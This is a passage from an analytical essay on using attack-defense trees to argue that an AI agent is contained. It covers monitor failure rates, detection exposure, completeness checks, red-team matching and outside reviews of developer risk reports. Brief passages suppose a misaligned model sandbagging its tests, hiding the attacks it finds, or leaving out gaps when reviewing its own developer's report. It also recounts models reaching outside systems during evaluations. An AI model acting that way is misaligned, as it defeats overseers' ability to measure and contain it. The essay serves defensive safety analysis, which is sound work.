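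Fila and Wideł then recalculate the front with different countermeasures in place. Thorough background checks on new employees remove the last attack, in which the customer gets hired as a technician. Adding password authentication and a limit on failed logins removes no other attacks. This analysis is useful to an electricity company, but the company has to choose which of the 256 possible combinations of the tree's eight countermeasures to try, and Fila and Wideł don't include the countermeasures' prices.

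Adding measures also makes the front longer. For one random tree with 46 nodes and no repeated actions, Fila and Wideł found five optimal combinations of values with three measures and 2,151 with seven. Calculating the longer front took under six seconds, but a person could hardly choose among so many combinations. Repeated actions can slow the calculation more. On a 47-node tree with 13 repeated actions, their method of repeated bottom-up runs took almost 14 minutes with seven measures, while working from the list of pairs took 28 seconds.

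### Who knows what

A defender who pays and an attacker who responds look like players in a game. Kordy, Mauw and colleagues (2010), in *Attack—Defense Trees and Two-Player Binary Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games Are Equivalent*, show that this is more than a resemblance. In the games they consider, two players take turns, and at the end one has won and the other has lost. An attack-defense tree turns into such a game as follows:

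| In the tree | In the game |
|---|---|
| A player's basic action | The player chooses whether to take it |
| OR | The player chooses which part to pursue |
| AND | The other player chooses which part the first one has to achieve |
| Countermeasure | The other player chooses whether to use it, and if not, the first player still has to achieve the goal |

The rule for AND lets the opponent choose the part. This is equivalent to requiring every part, because a player who needs them all can succeed only if the opponent can't pick one that will fail.

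Kordy and colleagues prove that a player can force a win in the game exactly when that player has a set of basic actions in the tree that succeeds whatever the other side does. They also show how to translate any game of this kind into a tree.

In the running example, the developer wins the game, but only because working safeguards count as moves the developer can choose. The equivalence covers only whether an attack succeeds, not costs or probabilities.

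It also avoids the question of what each side knows. Players in the game see every earlier move, whereas each side in the tree has a fixed set of actions. This makes no difference while actions are free, because each side can take all of its actions. Kordy and colleagues left costs and hidden information to later work.

When defenses cost money, the order of moves matters. In the two-route example, the defender must spend 12 for full protection because the attacker chooses a route after seeing the defenses. A defender who could wait for the attacker to choose would spend only 4 or 8, depending on the route.

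In a containment argument, it is sensible to assume that the attacker sees the defenses. The safeguards are in place before the agent starts work, and an agent on an internal network may be able to read the documents that describe them. RobotCorp similarly assumes that its agent has read the review process. If the agent knows less, its easiest successful attack can only be harder to find, so the assumption is cautious.

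Assuming that the agent can see the chosen defenses is too cautious when checks are random. Suppose reviewers can inspect only half of the agent's transfers. If the tree treats the choice of which half as a defense the agent can see, the inspections are worthless. But if the reviewers draw transfers at random, each transfer has a 50% chance of inspection even if the agent knows everything about the procedure. The tree should therefore include random inspection as one defense with a probability, not as a choice among visible defenses.

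Fedorov criticizes most methods for treating the two sides as static, when real attackers and defenders keep adjusting to each other. His software converts a tree into a turn-based game, much like those of Aslanyan and colleagues, that a model checker can analyze. Users can also query part of a tree. Separate acts need different names, because the software merges all nodes with the same name.

### What an attack costs a model

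Pricing the steps of an attack makes sense for a burglar, who has limited money and something to gain, but a misaligned model spends no money on them. If both routes in the two-route example are free, the four packages give (0, 0), (4, 0), (8, 0) and (12, ∞), and the front shrinks to (0, 0) and (12, ∞). The defense that cost 4 worked by making the attack more expensive, which doesn't hinder an attacker that spends no money.

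The developer rations some resources, such as the agent's computing time, but the agent also needs them for its ordinary work. The analyst has to define the attacker's cost differently to keep any option between "no protection" and "full protection" on the front.

**The number of safeguards that must fail** is the size of the smallest set O in the list of pairs. It is 1 in the original running example and 2 with a filter that covers both routes. An engineer can use this count early in a design, before anyone has taken measurements. But an access limit that works 99% of the time counts the same as a response that works 90% of the time. Two safeguards that depend on the same data feed also count as two, unless the author has drawn the feed as a separate node.

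**The skill required** for an attack is a measure that security engineers already use, and a developer can test a model's skills. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. To judge what the model could do, METR drew on estimates it had made separately of the model's "time horizon", which is how long a software task the model can complete.

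Unlike money, skill isn't used up when an attacker uses it. A safeguard that raises the required skill from basic to advanced therefore achieves nothing against a model with advanced skills, however often the model has to use those skills. The calculation also treats ten advanced steps the same as one, even though each step is another chance to fail. Models have uneven abilities, which Fila and Wideł's separate scales help to capture, but the levels on those scales are based on human careers. For instance, "advanced" technical skill is what a graduate of a technical vocational school has.

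The more basic problem is that an argument from skill relies on what the model cannot do, so it no longer holds once the developer installs a better model. A misaligned model may also perform worse in tests than it could, so it is safer to treat its measured skill as a minimum.

**Exposure to detection** comes closest to a price that a model might care about, since getting caught could end its deployment. It can even behave like money in the calculation. If step i of an attack has a probability pᵢ of raising a flag, and the steps are independent, the analyst can define:

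exposure = −ln(1 − p₁) − ln(1 − p₂) − ...

As with costs, exposures add up at an AND node, and the attacker takes the lowest one at an OR node. If three steps each have a 20% chance of raising a flag, their total exposure is about 0.67, and the chance that none of them raises a flag is e^(−0.67), or 51%.

This measure leaves out whether anybody responds to the flag in time, so an attack with low exposure may not be a harmful one. An analyst could also count the monitor twice, once as a countermeasure in the tree and again in the attacker's exposure. Above all, exposure counts against an attack only if the model has a reason to avoid getting caught. Fila and Wideł mention earlier work that calculates an attacker's expected profit from the gain, the costs, the chance of getting caught and the penalty. An analyst can estimate the penalty for a thief, but estimating it for a model would require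 knowing the model's goals, and a containment argument is supposed to work without that knowledge.

### Spending against the chance of harm

The claim in the running example is an upper bound on the probability of the root event, so the developer can plot that probability against the price of the safeguards and leave out the attacker's cost.

Aslanyan and Nielson's older method suits this problem better than the newer framework of Copae and colleagues, in which a defense, once bought, works unless the attacker has a way around it. No monitor is that reliable. Aslanyan and Nielson's method works for either player, so the developer can pay for actions while the agent's are free. Its two probabilities for each action also fit well, because a developer usually pays to improve a safeguard that already exists.

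Suppose the developer can raise m from 0.95 to 0.98 for $40,000, raise r from 0.90 to 0.98 for $60,000, or add a filter that blocks 70% of transfers for $50,000. The prices are invented. The last column is for the worst case, in which the filter misses every transfer that gets past the other safeguards.

| Package | Price | Safeguards that must fail | Chance, if the filter fails independently | Chance, if the filter stops nothing new |
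|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 1 | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| Monitor | $40,000 | 1 | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Filter | $50,000 | 2 | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Response | $60,000 | 1 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Monitor and filter | $90,000 | 2 | 3.8% | 12.7% |
| Monitor and response | $100,000 | 1 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Response and filter | $110,000 | 2 | 2.3% | 7.8% |
| All three | $150,000 | 2 | 1.5% | 4.9% |

If the filter fails independently, it is the cheapest way to meet the 5% limit, and neither the faster response alone nor the combination of monitor and response is on the front. If the filter stops only attacks that the other safeguards already stop, every package that includes it drops off the front. The cheapest way to meet the limit is then to improve both the monitor and the response, which costs twice as much as the filter. A developer who chose by the number of safeguards that must fail would buy the filter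 in both cases.

The developer could spend some of the $50,000 difference on running the filter on the staged transfers that the other safeguards missed, to find out which column is right. Without such a test, the monitor and response are the safer purchase. With them, the two routes' chances of success add up to 4.96%, so the overall chance of success stays below 5% no matter how often failures on the two routes coincide.

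The table assumes that the safeguards' prices can be added, but two safeguards may cost less together if they share staff or equipment. The prices also leave out some losses, such as the work the agent doesn't get done while it waits for a reviewer.

A front is also useful after the developer has met the limit, because British safety regulation still requires any further reduction in risk that is reasonably practicable. If tests show that the filter fails independently, the developer meets the limit for $50,000. Spending another $60,000 on a faster response would then cut the remaining risk from 4.6% to 2.3%. Someone still has to judge whether that is worth the money, based on how bad it would be for 1,000 customer records to get out.

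## Checking for missing branches

If the developer in the running example raises both m and r to 0.98, the calculated chance of the root event falls to 4.9%. But the agent may also have a third route that the tree omits. The 5% claim then holds only if that route succeeds less than about once in 1,200 attempts. If it succeeds half the time, the true chance is 52%, but the calculation still gives 4.9%. Measuring the existing leaves more carefully won't reveal the error, because the missing route isn't among them.

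### What can be proved

In *Is my attack tree correct?*, Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy (2017) define what it means for a tree to cover every attack on a system. They describe the system as a transition system, which lists its possible states and the steps between them. An attack is a path through these states. Each node in the tree has two conditions instead of a short label, one for where the attacker starts and one for where the attacker has to end up. The node stands for every path from the first to the second.

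In one example, an attacker wants to reach a safe in the inner room of a building without being caught on camera. The building has two locked doors, a window that may be open, and a camera that the attacker can switch off. A state records the attacker's position and seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether the window is open, which gives 384 combinations. The tree has one branch for getting in through the open window and another for using the doors when the window is closed.

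A node's refinement also stands for a set of paths. Audinot and colleagues compare the two sets and define four properties:

| Property | Meaning | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Meet | At least one path is in both sets | The minimum for a tree worth analyzing |
| Under-Match | Every path in the refinement achieves the goal | Finding a real weakness |
| Over-Match | Every path that achieves the goal is in the refinement | Designing defenses |
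| Match | The two sets are the same | An exact description |

A containment argument needs Over-Match at every node. Without Under-Match, the tree may include attacks that wouldn't work, which only makes the agent look more dangerous than it is.

Audinot and colleagues show how Over-Match can fail by adding a window in the roof and changing both branches to require that it is closed. Every path in the refinement still reaches the safe undetected, but neither branch covers an attacker who comes through the roof. Software can find such gaps by comparing the sets of paths. For OR and ordered AND nodes, this takes only moderately more time as the system grows, but Audinot and colleagues give no such guarantee for ordinary AND nodes. The system also grows quickly, since each new yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations.

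A person is unlikely to draw a tree that has the Match property, because experts don't know everything about a system and often reuse trees from similar systems. Experts who work from example scenarios usually produce a tree with the Meet property, which rules out very little.

### Why the question moves to the system model

If the real building has a roof window but the transition system doesn't, the check misses the window and the tree passes. The developer has therefore replaced the question "Does the tree include every attack?" with "Does the transition system include every step that the real system allows?"

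The new question is easier in that engineers can answer much of it from network maps and permission lists, without having to imagine attacks. The software then checks combinations of steps that nobody thought of. But the maps and lists describe the system as its designers intended it, which may differ from the actual system the agent works in.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A transition system based on the evaluation's design would have had no step from the simulation to the internet, so a tree could have had the Over-Match property for that transition system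 and still have had no branch for what happened.

An author can avoid some omissions by splitting a goal into a condition and its opposite. For example, the access limit either permits an action or forbids it, so a tree that divides the agent's actions this way can't leave any out. However, the leaf values may still fail to account for some of those actions. In the running example, which nearly follows this pattern, the copies of customer records in the developer's monitoring system would fall under a1 or a2 instead of forming a third route, but the tests behind m and l may never have included them. A single value is also harder to justify for a broader leaf.

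### Comparison with a taxonomy

Few developers will have a complete transition system for a company network, so they also need practical checks. The easiest is to compare the tree with a published list of attack techniques, such as MITRE ATT&CK. The engineers who drew trees for cash machines also used a taxonomy. For each technique on the list, the developer identifies the branch that covers it or writes down why it can't happen in this deployment. A reviewer can then challenge the reasons as well as the branches.

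New attacks can take a long time to reach such a list. *SynAT* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives five examples of software flaws that programmers discussed on the website Stack Overflow before a public database disclosed them. The delays ranged from 13 to 809 days, and four were over 400. Private collections can also become outdated. Huawei had a collection of 241 attack trees, but had not updated 77% of them in four years.

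The problem is probably worse for attacks by a misaligned model, because most published techniques come from human attackers. A developer should therefore use a taxonomy to catch oversights, but shouldn't treat a match for every entry as evidence that the tree is complete.

### Independent teams

The developer can next ask two teams to list attacks without seeing the tree or each other's work. Suppose one team finds 20 attacks and the other finds 15, with 12 in common. Together they know of 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 attacks. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the attacks that exist, then its 15 attacks are 60% of the total:

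total = 15 / 0.6 = (20 × 15) / 12 = 25

This suggests that two attacks are still unknown. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals, releasing them and counting how many animals in the next catch are marked.

The teams need a rule for when two attacks are the same, because the estimate is sensitive to the overlap. If they had only 10 attacks in common, the estimated total would be 30, with five unknown. A reasonable rule, based on the list of pairs, is to count two attacks as one if they have the same P and O.

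A more serious problem is that the estimate assumes that attacks found by one team are no easier than others for the second team to find. In practice, some attacks are obvious to everybody and others are obscure. Suppose these are the true numbers:

| Kind of attack | Exist | First team finds | Second team finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 15 | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Obscure | 50 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
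| All | 65 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

The teams report the same three numbers as before, so the estimate is still 25, but 65 attacks exist and 42 of them are unknown. The estimate is too low even though neither team copied the other and the overlap within each row is about what chance would produce. An attack that neither team could think of doesn't affect the three numbers, and there are likely to be more such attacks when the teams have the same training, taxonomy or AI tools.

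The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on the network and the other on permissions, their lists of attacks will have little overlap, however thorough the teams are. But for teams with the same assignment, shared blind spots are the more likely problem, and these make the estimate too low, so a developer should treat it as a minimum. The developer should keep looking if the estimate suggests that ten attacks are missing, but an estimate of zero is only weak evidence that the tree is complete.

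Anthropic's search for incidents illustrates this on a small scale. Its first search, by an AI agent, started from about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident there in August 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. This search found all four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

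The wider search is much better evidence than the first search, but four incidents are a small sample. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four also came from evaluations built by the same partner, and Anthropic already knew about them when it started the wider search. Incidents of a different kind could be harder to find.

### Matching tests to the tree

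The last practical check is to attack the system. The developer freezes a version of the tree, then has a red team that hasn't seen it attack a realistic copy of the deployment. For each attack that succeeds, the developer records the agent's actions and the safeguards that failed, and looks for a matching pair. For example, an attack matches ({a1}, {r}) if the agent took a harmful action within its permitted work and the response came too late. If no pair matches, the tree is missing a branch or has one drawn incorrectly.

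The developer has to compare the safeguards as well as the actions. Suppose records leave the network even though the monitor flagged the action, the response came in time and the access limit held. The tree's formula makes this outcome impossible, so the tree must be wrong. Comparing only the actions would miss this error, because a1 and a2 are both in the tree.

Software can help with the comparison. *Bridging Threat Models and Detections* (2025) defines an attack tree's meaning as a set of traces, the sequences of observable actions that carry out the attack. An attack tree has no loops, so the set is finite, and a program can check whether the relevant steps in a test log form one of these traces. This check can also find errors in the order of steps, which the list of pairs can't reveal.

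If 60 different attacks all match, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the tree is missing at most 5% of the attacks this red team would come up with. If one doesn't match, the developer should add a branch for it and start again with new attacks, because the old ones will now match by design. As with tests of leaf values, a capable agent might choose attacks unlike those the red team tried.

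### Trees drawn by software

A developer could also generate a tree automatically instead of asking another team for one. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) presents DefenseWeaver, a system that generates attack trees for cars. An engineer gives it a threat scenario and a description of the car's components, including their hardware, software versions and connections. DefenseWeaver finds the routes from the attacker's entry points to the target and divides them into small pieces. One AI agent writes a subtree for each piece, another assembles the subtrees and can send back any that don't fit together, and a third rates the risk. The system also learns from threat analyses by experts.

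DefenseWeaver found 11 attack paths in four automotive projects. Penetration testers confirmed them, and the manufacturers and suppliers fixed them. In a comparison over six scenarios, its trees scored 105% higher than human experts' trees for novelty and 44% higher for fit to the system, but were slightly more redundant. The experts had overlooked unconventional attacks and included some elements that were wrong for the system. Companies have used DefenseWeaver to generate more than 8,200 trees.

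SynAT builds attack trees from Stack Overflow discussions instead of from a description of a system. A language model picks out the sentences that may describe an attack, another model extracts the steps and the relations between them, and fixed rules turn these into a tree. For example, it can turn one discussion about stealing a login session into a tree with two alternatives, getting into the user's computer or intercepting the traffic.

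Jiang and colleagues tested SynAT on 5,070 posts and released a dataset of 1,354 trees. SynAT scored 81% for steps and 88% for relations on F1, which combines the share of its output that is correct with the share of the correct material it finds. It scored higher than the methods they compared it with, but a person would still have to check the trees, since a single missing step can change what a tree means.

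The two systems can miss different attacks. DefenseWeaver depends on the engineer's description of the car, and SynAT can't find an attack that nobody has discussed. The 11 confirmed paths show that DefenseWeaver finds real attacks that people want to fix, but not how many it missed.

For a containment argument, a model-generated tree would be more useful alongside trees from other teams than as the only tree, particularly if the model that draws it is closely related to the agent. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes Claude's review of the report's assessment of misalignment risk. Such a review may find real gaps, but a misaligned model could have a reason to leave some out, so the developer shouldn't count it as independent.

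### Starting from the controls

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which researchers have already applied to containment, starts from a map of the system's controls, whereas an attack tree starts from the attacker's goal. STPA distinguishes losses from hazards. *E-LENS* (2025) describes hazards as states where no loss has occurred yet but one could follow. In the running example, the loss is the root event, and a hazard might be that the agent has access to 1,000 records and an open connection to a machine outside the network.

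For each way in which the system could enter a hazardous state, analysts write a constraint on the design. They usually consider four ways in which a control action could be unsafe. For the developer's command to stop the agent, the results might be:

| Problem with the command | Example | In the tree? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The monitor doesn't flag the action | Yes, under m |
| Somebody gives it at the wrong moment | It interrupts a database update and leaves an unprotected copy of the records | No |
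| Somebody gives it too late | The records have already left | Yes, under r |
| Somebody lifts it too soon | A colleague restarts the agent before anyone has canceled the transfer | No |

The two problems missing from the tree can occur even when everyone follows the rules and every component works. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) explains that safety engineers turned to methods like STPA because studying individual components was not enough for complex systems. They also had to study how software, physical parts and people affected one another.

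*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* claims that high assurance requires a systematic method for finding hazards, because without one nobody could be confident that the analysis had included every significant risk. It also cites Greenblatt's prediction that AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, and replies that STPA could still improve their ordinary risk assessments.

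The claim is reasonable, but a systematic method doesn't guarantee completeness, because the analysts draw the map of controls themselves and won't ask about any control they left out. STPA also doesn't provide probabilities, so the developer would have to add its findings to the tree before calculating their effect on the 5% claim. *From Silos to Systems* also notes that engineers have traditionally used STPA where people agree on what is unsafe, such as a plane crash, whereas people often disagree about what is unsafe in AI systems. This matters less in the running example, because the claim already specifies the loss.

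The STPA is probably best done by people who haven't seen the tree, with the tree's author then checking whether the tree has a branch for each of their scenarios. Because STPA leads them to ask different questions, their blind spots should overlap less with the author's than those of another team drawing attack trees.

### When the attacker is more capable

All of these checks rely on people, or on AI systems that people trust, to think of attacks or describe the system. An agent more capable than any of them might find an attack that isn't in the tree, the taxonomy or the tests. Two teams could agree almost perfectly and every test could match the tree, even if the tree omitted important attacks that nobody involved could find.

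One reply is that containment restricts what an agent can do, however clever it is. If an environment has only one connection to the outside, engineers can protect that connection without listing every way an agent might try to use it. In the tree, this protection is a countermeasure attached to the root, such as the filter on outgoing traffic. The Over-Match check has the same advantage, since it covers every path the system model allows, including those that only a very capable agent would find.

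This is the strongest reply, but it assumes the developer knows the rules. Real systems contain misconfigurations and unknown software flaws, and a more capable agent is more likely to find them. A filter also has to recognize customer records, and the developer can estimate how often it does so only from attacks somebody has thought of. An agent also usually needs more than one connection to do useful work.

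The developer could also use AI models as capable as the agent to search for attacks. This narrows the gap in ability between the searchers and the agent, but if the agent is misaligned, a copy of it might not report the attacks it finds. A different model could be as capable as the agent without sharing its goals, but the developer would need evidence of both the capability and the difference in goals.

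Another option is to limit the claim to agents that the red team can match, and to test whether the model is one of them. The argument then expires when a more capable model arrives, which might be soon. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is hard to confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI even over a period of months, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve AI will suddenly become much more capable.

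Finally, the developer could reserve part of the limit for unknown attacks, for example by requiring the attacks in the tree to stay below 4% and leaving 1% for the rest. This makes the assumption explicit, but justifying the 1% would require knowing a good deal about the missing attacks.

Together, these replies make a reasonable case when the agent is no more capable than the red team and works in a simple environment, but they don't answer the objection when the agent is far more capable. A tree could still show that such an agent's containment was inadequate, because one good attack is enough, but a low value at the root would be weak evidence that containment would hold.

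### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic's August 2026 report is a useful test of outside review because it makes a real argument about misalignment in models already in use. One of its eight main claims, "Threat modeling is sufficient", serves the same purpose as the claim that a tree includes every route that matters. The threat modeling claim takes up about two of the report's 186 pages, while the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities takes up about nine.

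The claims about safeguards vary in strength. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from a severe, undiscovered misalignment that affected the model's behavior everywhere. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claims that the models don't have strong covert capabilities and that such a misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

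Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

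This weakens a containment argument even though the reviewers agreed with Anthropic's rating, because the rating may not hold for the next model. Someone estimating m from the public evidence would probably have set it too high, so a reviewer of a safety case needs to see the failures as well as the summary statistics.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could find weaknesses in the reasoning but couldn't test the monitors or search the systems for missing attacks. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions.

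METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Earlier that year, METR (2026) had concluded that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

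Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, doubts that verifying companies' claims is the best use of outside investigators. She considers the claims too imprecise to verify or disprove, and wants investigators to form their own hypotheses about the risks, look for evidence and publish as much of it as they can. This approach is also better for finding missing branches, because an investigator who checks only the leaves in a tree won't look at attacks outside it. A tree would at least address her complaint about imprecision. If a developer claims that the agent has only two routes to the root event, an investigator can disprove the claim by finding a third.

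## How the trees have worked in practice

Researchers have mostly tested whether people can read attack-defense trees and whether they like them, and the results are fairly good. There is less evidence that the trees help people find threats. None of the studies below compared a tree's forecast with what attackers did afterward.

Aerospace, defense and intelligence organizations use these trees, as do health care providers and financial companies, according to *Evaluating the understandability and user acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees* (Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues, 2025). The paper also lists commercial programs such as AttackTree, RiskTree and SecurITree, and academic ones such as ADTool. Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2025), in *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability*, point out that attack trees also appear in guidance from the British National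 Cyber Security Centre and the American standards institute NIST. But a method can become popular because it is easy to draw, and published accounts of how the versions with defenses performed are rare. When Fraile, Ford and colleagues published *Using attack-defense trees to analyze threats and countermeasures in an ATM* in 2016, they knew of only one earlier empirical test, on a warehouse.

### Three case studies

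Bagnato, Kordy and colleagues reported that earlier test in *Attribute Decoration of Attack-Defense Trees* (2012). Fila and Wideł published the third case study, *Attack–defense trees for abusing optical power meters*, in 2019.

| System | Who built the tree | Where the numbers came from | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio tags in a warehouse (Bagnato and colleagues) | Researchers from a university, a research institute and a software company | Four people, two playing attackers and two playing defenders | Guidelines for similar assessments |
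| Cash machine in a gas station (Fraile and colleagues) | Four security experts, two from industry and two academics | One expert's estimates, checked by the others | Lessons about the method |
| Home electricity meter (Fila and Wideł) | Two researchers, who extended an attack tree from industry | Seven people with about the same knowledge as the imagined attacker | The best defenses for three assumed budgets |

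It isn't clear that any owner bought or dropped a safeguard because of one of these trees. All three studies were mainly trials of the method.

Schweitzer's 2013 thesis describes a study of a warehouse that tracks its goods with radio tags. Schweitzer developed attack-defense trees with Kordy and colleagues. In the study, the attacker wants to stop the tags from working. The tree has 59 attack nodes and 20 defense nodes. The researchers included some extreme attacks, such as buying the warehouse, to provoke extreme values.

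The four players worked alone over a week. They had nine attributes to consider, such as cost, difficulty and the chance of detection, and they rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. They left about 15% of the entries blank. One question was whether a step required a special skill, and the two attackers had different skills in mind.

Even complete answers could be misleading once combined. One defender rated barbed wire on the fence as expensive and the other as cheap, both with a confidence of 4. The researchers' formula weights each rating by its confidence, so it combines the two into "average", again with a confidence of 4. Neither defender believed the cost was average, and the combined entry doesn't show that they disagreed. In a safety case, it would be better to keep both ratings as the ends of a range.

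The researchers then tried a simpler version with ten master's students, who estimated only cost, difficulty and time. For all three, the students left a larger share of estimates blank than the first group had. For difficulty, the share rose from 1.9% to 11.7%.

All four experts worked on the tree for a cash machine for six days, and the owner of the case study spent another ten days preparing, for a total of 34 person-days. Much of that time went into learning the method, and later changes to the tree were much faster. One branch, about connecting a device to the machine's computer, covers 900 attack vectors, each a set of steps that makes up a complete attack.

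The formal semantics helped the team find a serious mistake. Most attacks on cash machines involve both physical and digital steps, so the team first joined "physical attack" and "logical attack" with an AND. When they worked out the attack vectors this allowed, they found some in which the criminals used explosives and malware at the same time, so they changed the AND to an OR.

The defenses were harder to draw than the attacks. For example, a customer can block a stolen card, but this doesn't affect the theft, so "block card" doesn't fit well under "steal card" as a countermeasure. The team never found a satisfactory place for it. Several other measures also reduced the damage without preventing the attack, and each required a lengthy discussion. A containment tree has the same problem with monitors, although joining each monitor to a response with an AND solves much of it.

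Fraile and colleagues also warn that a large tree is hard to understand when someone returns to it after a long time. This would matter for a safety case because the developer has to update the tree whenever the agent's permissions change.

The electricity meter example uses the 68-node tree from the discussion of Pareto fronts, but here the defenses have prices. The attacker is an imagined engineering student who tampers with his own meter.

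Each of the seven participants spent about an hour estimating values, and settling their disagreements took another three hours. If they disagreed strongly, the person who had drawn the tree decided. For success probabilities, Fila and Wideł averaged the seven answers. In the same paper, they pass on advice from practitioners that such an average is meaningless because some participants may have misunderstood the question.

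They calculated the best defenses for two different aims. A comparison of two of the results shows how much the choice of aim matters:

| | Prevent as many attacks as possible | Make the cheapest attack as expensive as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed budget | €20,000 | €30,000 |
| Price of the chosen defenses | €13,920 | €21,020 |
| Cheapest remaining attack | €0 | €14 |
| Remaining attack most likely to succeed | 41%, for €500 | 64%, for €71 |

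An electricity company with the second aim would pay about €7,000 more and leave the student with a better chance of success. It would make the free attacks impossible, but a student who can afford €71 doesn't need them. The remaining attack with a 41% chance of success also requires bribing a technician, whereas the student can carry out the 64% attack alone.

The company could prevent all 33 attacks in the tree for €33,120. No real company made this choice, and Fila and Wideł do not compare their estimates with records of actual theft.

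The clearest example of a tree that led to a change in defenses is older, and Fraile and colleagues mention it only in passing. In 2001, a red team working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, carried out its planned attacks on a system without being detected. The team then gave DARPA its attack tree, which helped the agency change its countermeasures. A red team would contribute to a containment argument in a similar way. But DARPA also learned that the attacks had worked, so it is hard to tell how much the tree helped beyond that.

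### Can people read them?

Broccia and colleagues tested people who mostly knew little or nothing about attack-defense trees. The first experiment had 25 participants from universities and research institutes, and the second had 49, nearly all of them computer engineering students. After a short training session, participants in both answered true-or-false questions about the rules of the notation and yes-or-no questions about trees for familiar crimes, such as burglary. They also had to extend some trees.

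| Task | First experiment | Second experiment (47 analyzed) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the rules | 78% | 81% |
| Reading a tree | 91% | 92% |
| Extending a tree | 61% | 75% |
| Average | 77% | 83% |

The researchers considered a score of 60% sufficient, based on Italian grading standards. This is a low bar for the questions about rules and reading, because guessing would give about 50%. Extending a tree is closest to what someone writing a safety case has to do, and the first group did not score significantly above 60% on it. The second group did better, possibly because it worked on paper instead of in an online editor.

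Both groups liked the trees, giving them median ease-of-use ratings of 4.25 and 4.63 out of 5. However, these ratings are a weak guide to how well people understood the trees. In the first experiment, people with higher comprehension scores tended to find the trees easier to use, but in the second there was no significant link.

Schiele and Gadyatskaya asked whether people need a technical background. Their participants were 102 undergraduates at Leiden University. Of these, 53 studied computer science, and most of the other 49 studied law, governance or policy. The computer science students had an average of three years of programming experience, and the others had two and a half months. Both groups had the same 90-minute lecture, followed by an optional quiz and a homework assignment.

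The groups had similar results on most measures, and the paper concludes that a limited technical background is enough. Similar results don't mean that either group did well, though. In the quiz, both could find the root of a tree about 90% of the time, but the computer science students got 45% of the questions about attack vectors right and the others got 34%.

That result is worrying for anyone who hopes executives or regulators will check a containment tree. A reviewer who can't work out the attack vectors can't tell which safeguards are meant to keep the agent from causing the root event. The developer could reduce the problem by printing the list of pairs beside the tree, so that reviewers don't have to derive it.

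The homework had a similar weakness. Students received a written description of an attack and had to draw the tree for it. Of 89 trees, 57 matched the original, but the comparison only counted things like nodes, refinements and levels. A tree with a countermeasure attached to the wrong node, like the misplaced access limit in the running example, could still have counted as a match.

Schiele and Gadyatskaya report that Lallie and colleagues, by contrast, found that people with a computing background did much better with fault trees. They suspect this was because of technical labels such as "sshd_bof(1,2)", and they had chosen trees without technical terms for their own study. A containment tree would be full of technical terms unless its author replaced them, so the less favorable result from Lallie and colleagues may be more relevant.

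### Do people find more threats?

People who understand a tree can still fail to think of an attack. The best evidence on how well trees help people find attacks comes from comparisons with misuse cases, which describe unwanted actions in the same format that software designers use for ordinary ones. Opdahl and Sindre compared how many threats participants identified with each method, and Fraile and colleagues report that participants found more with attack trees. According to Schiele and Gadyatskaya, Karpati and colleagues repeated the comparison with industry practitioners and got similar results.

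The participants in Opdahl and Sindre's study had similar opinions of the two methods, even though one worked better. Broccia and colleagues, by contrast, describe experiments in which users preferred a graphical method called CORAS to a textual one but found threats about equally well with either. A developer therefore shouldn't choose a method just because the security team enjoys using it.

The comparisons with misuse cases used attack trees without defenses. I'd guess the advantage carries over to attack-defense trees, since adding defenses encourages people to ask how an attacker would get around them. But adding defenses takes time that people could spend looking for other attacks.

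People who find more threats with one method than with another may still miss most of them. In tests of STRIDE, a widely used checklist of threat types, people identified threats that were largely correct but missed many others. A containment argument needs a nearly complete list of attacks, which is a much higher standard than outperforming misuse cases.

Practitioners' approval is also weak evidence that a set of trees is complete. In the evaluation by Jiang and colleagues, security analysts accepted 102 of 121 machine-generated trees. Of the 19 they didn't accept, 13 described attacks already in Huawei's collection and six were hard to understand. The analysts could judge whether a tree was new and readable, but not how many attacks were missing from the whole set.

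### Do the predictions come true?

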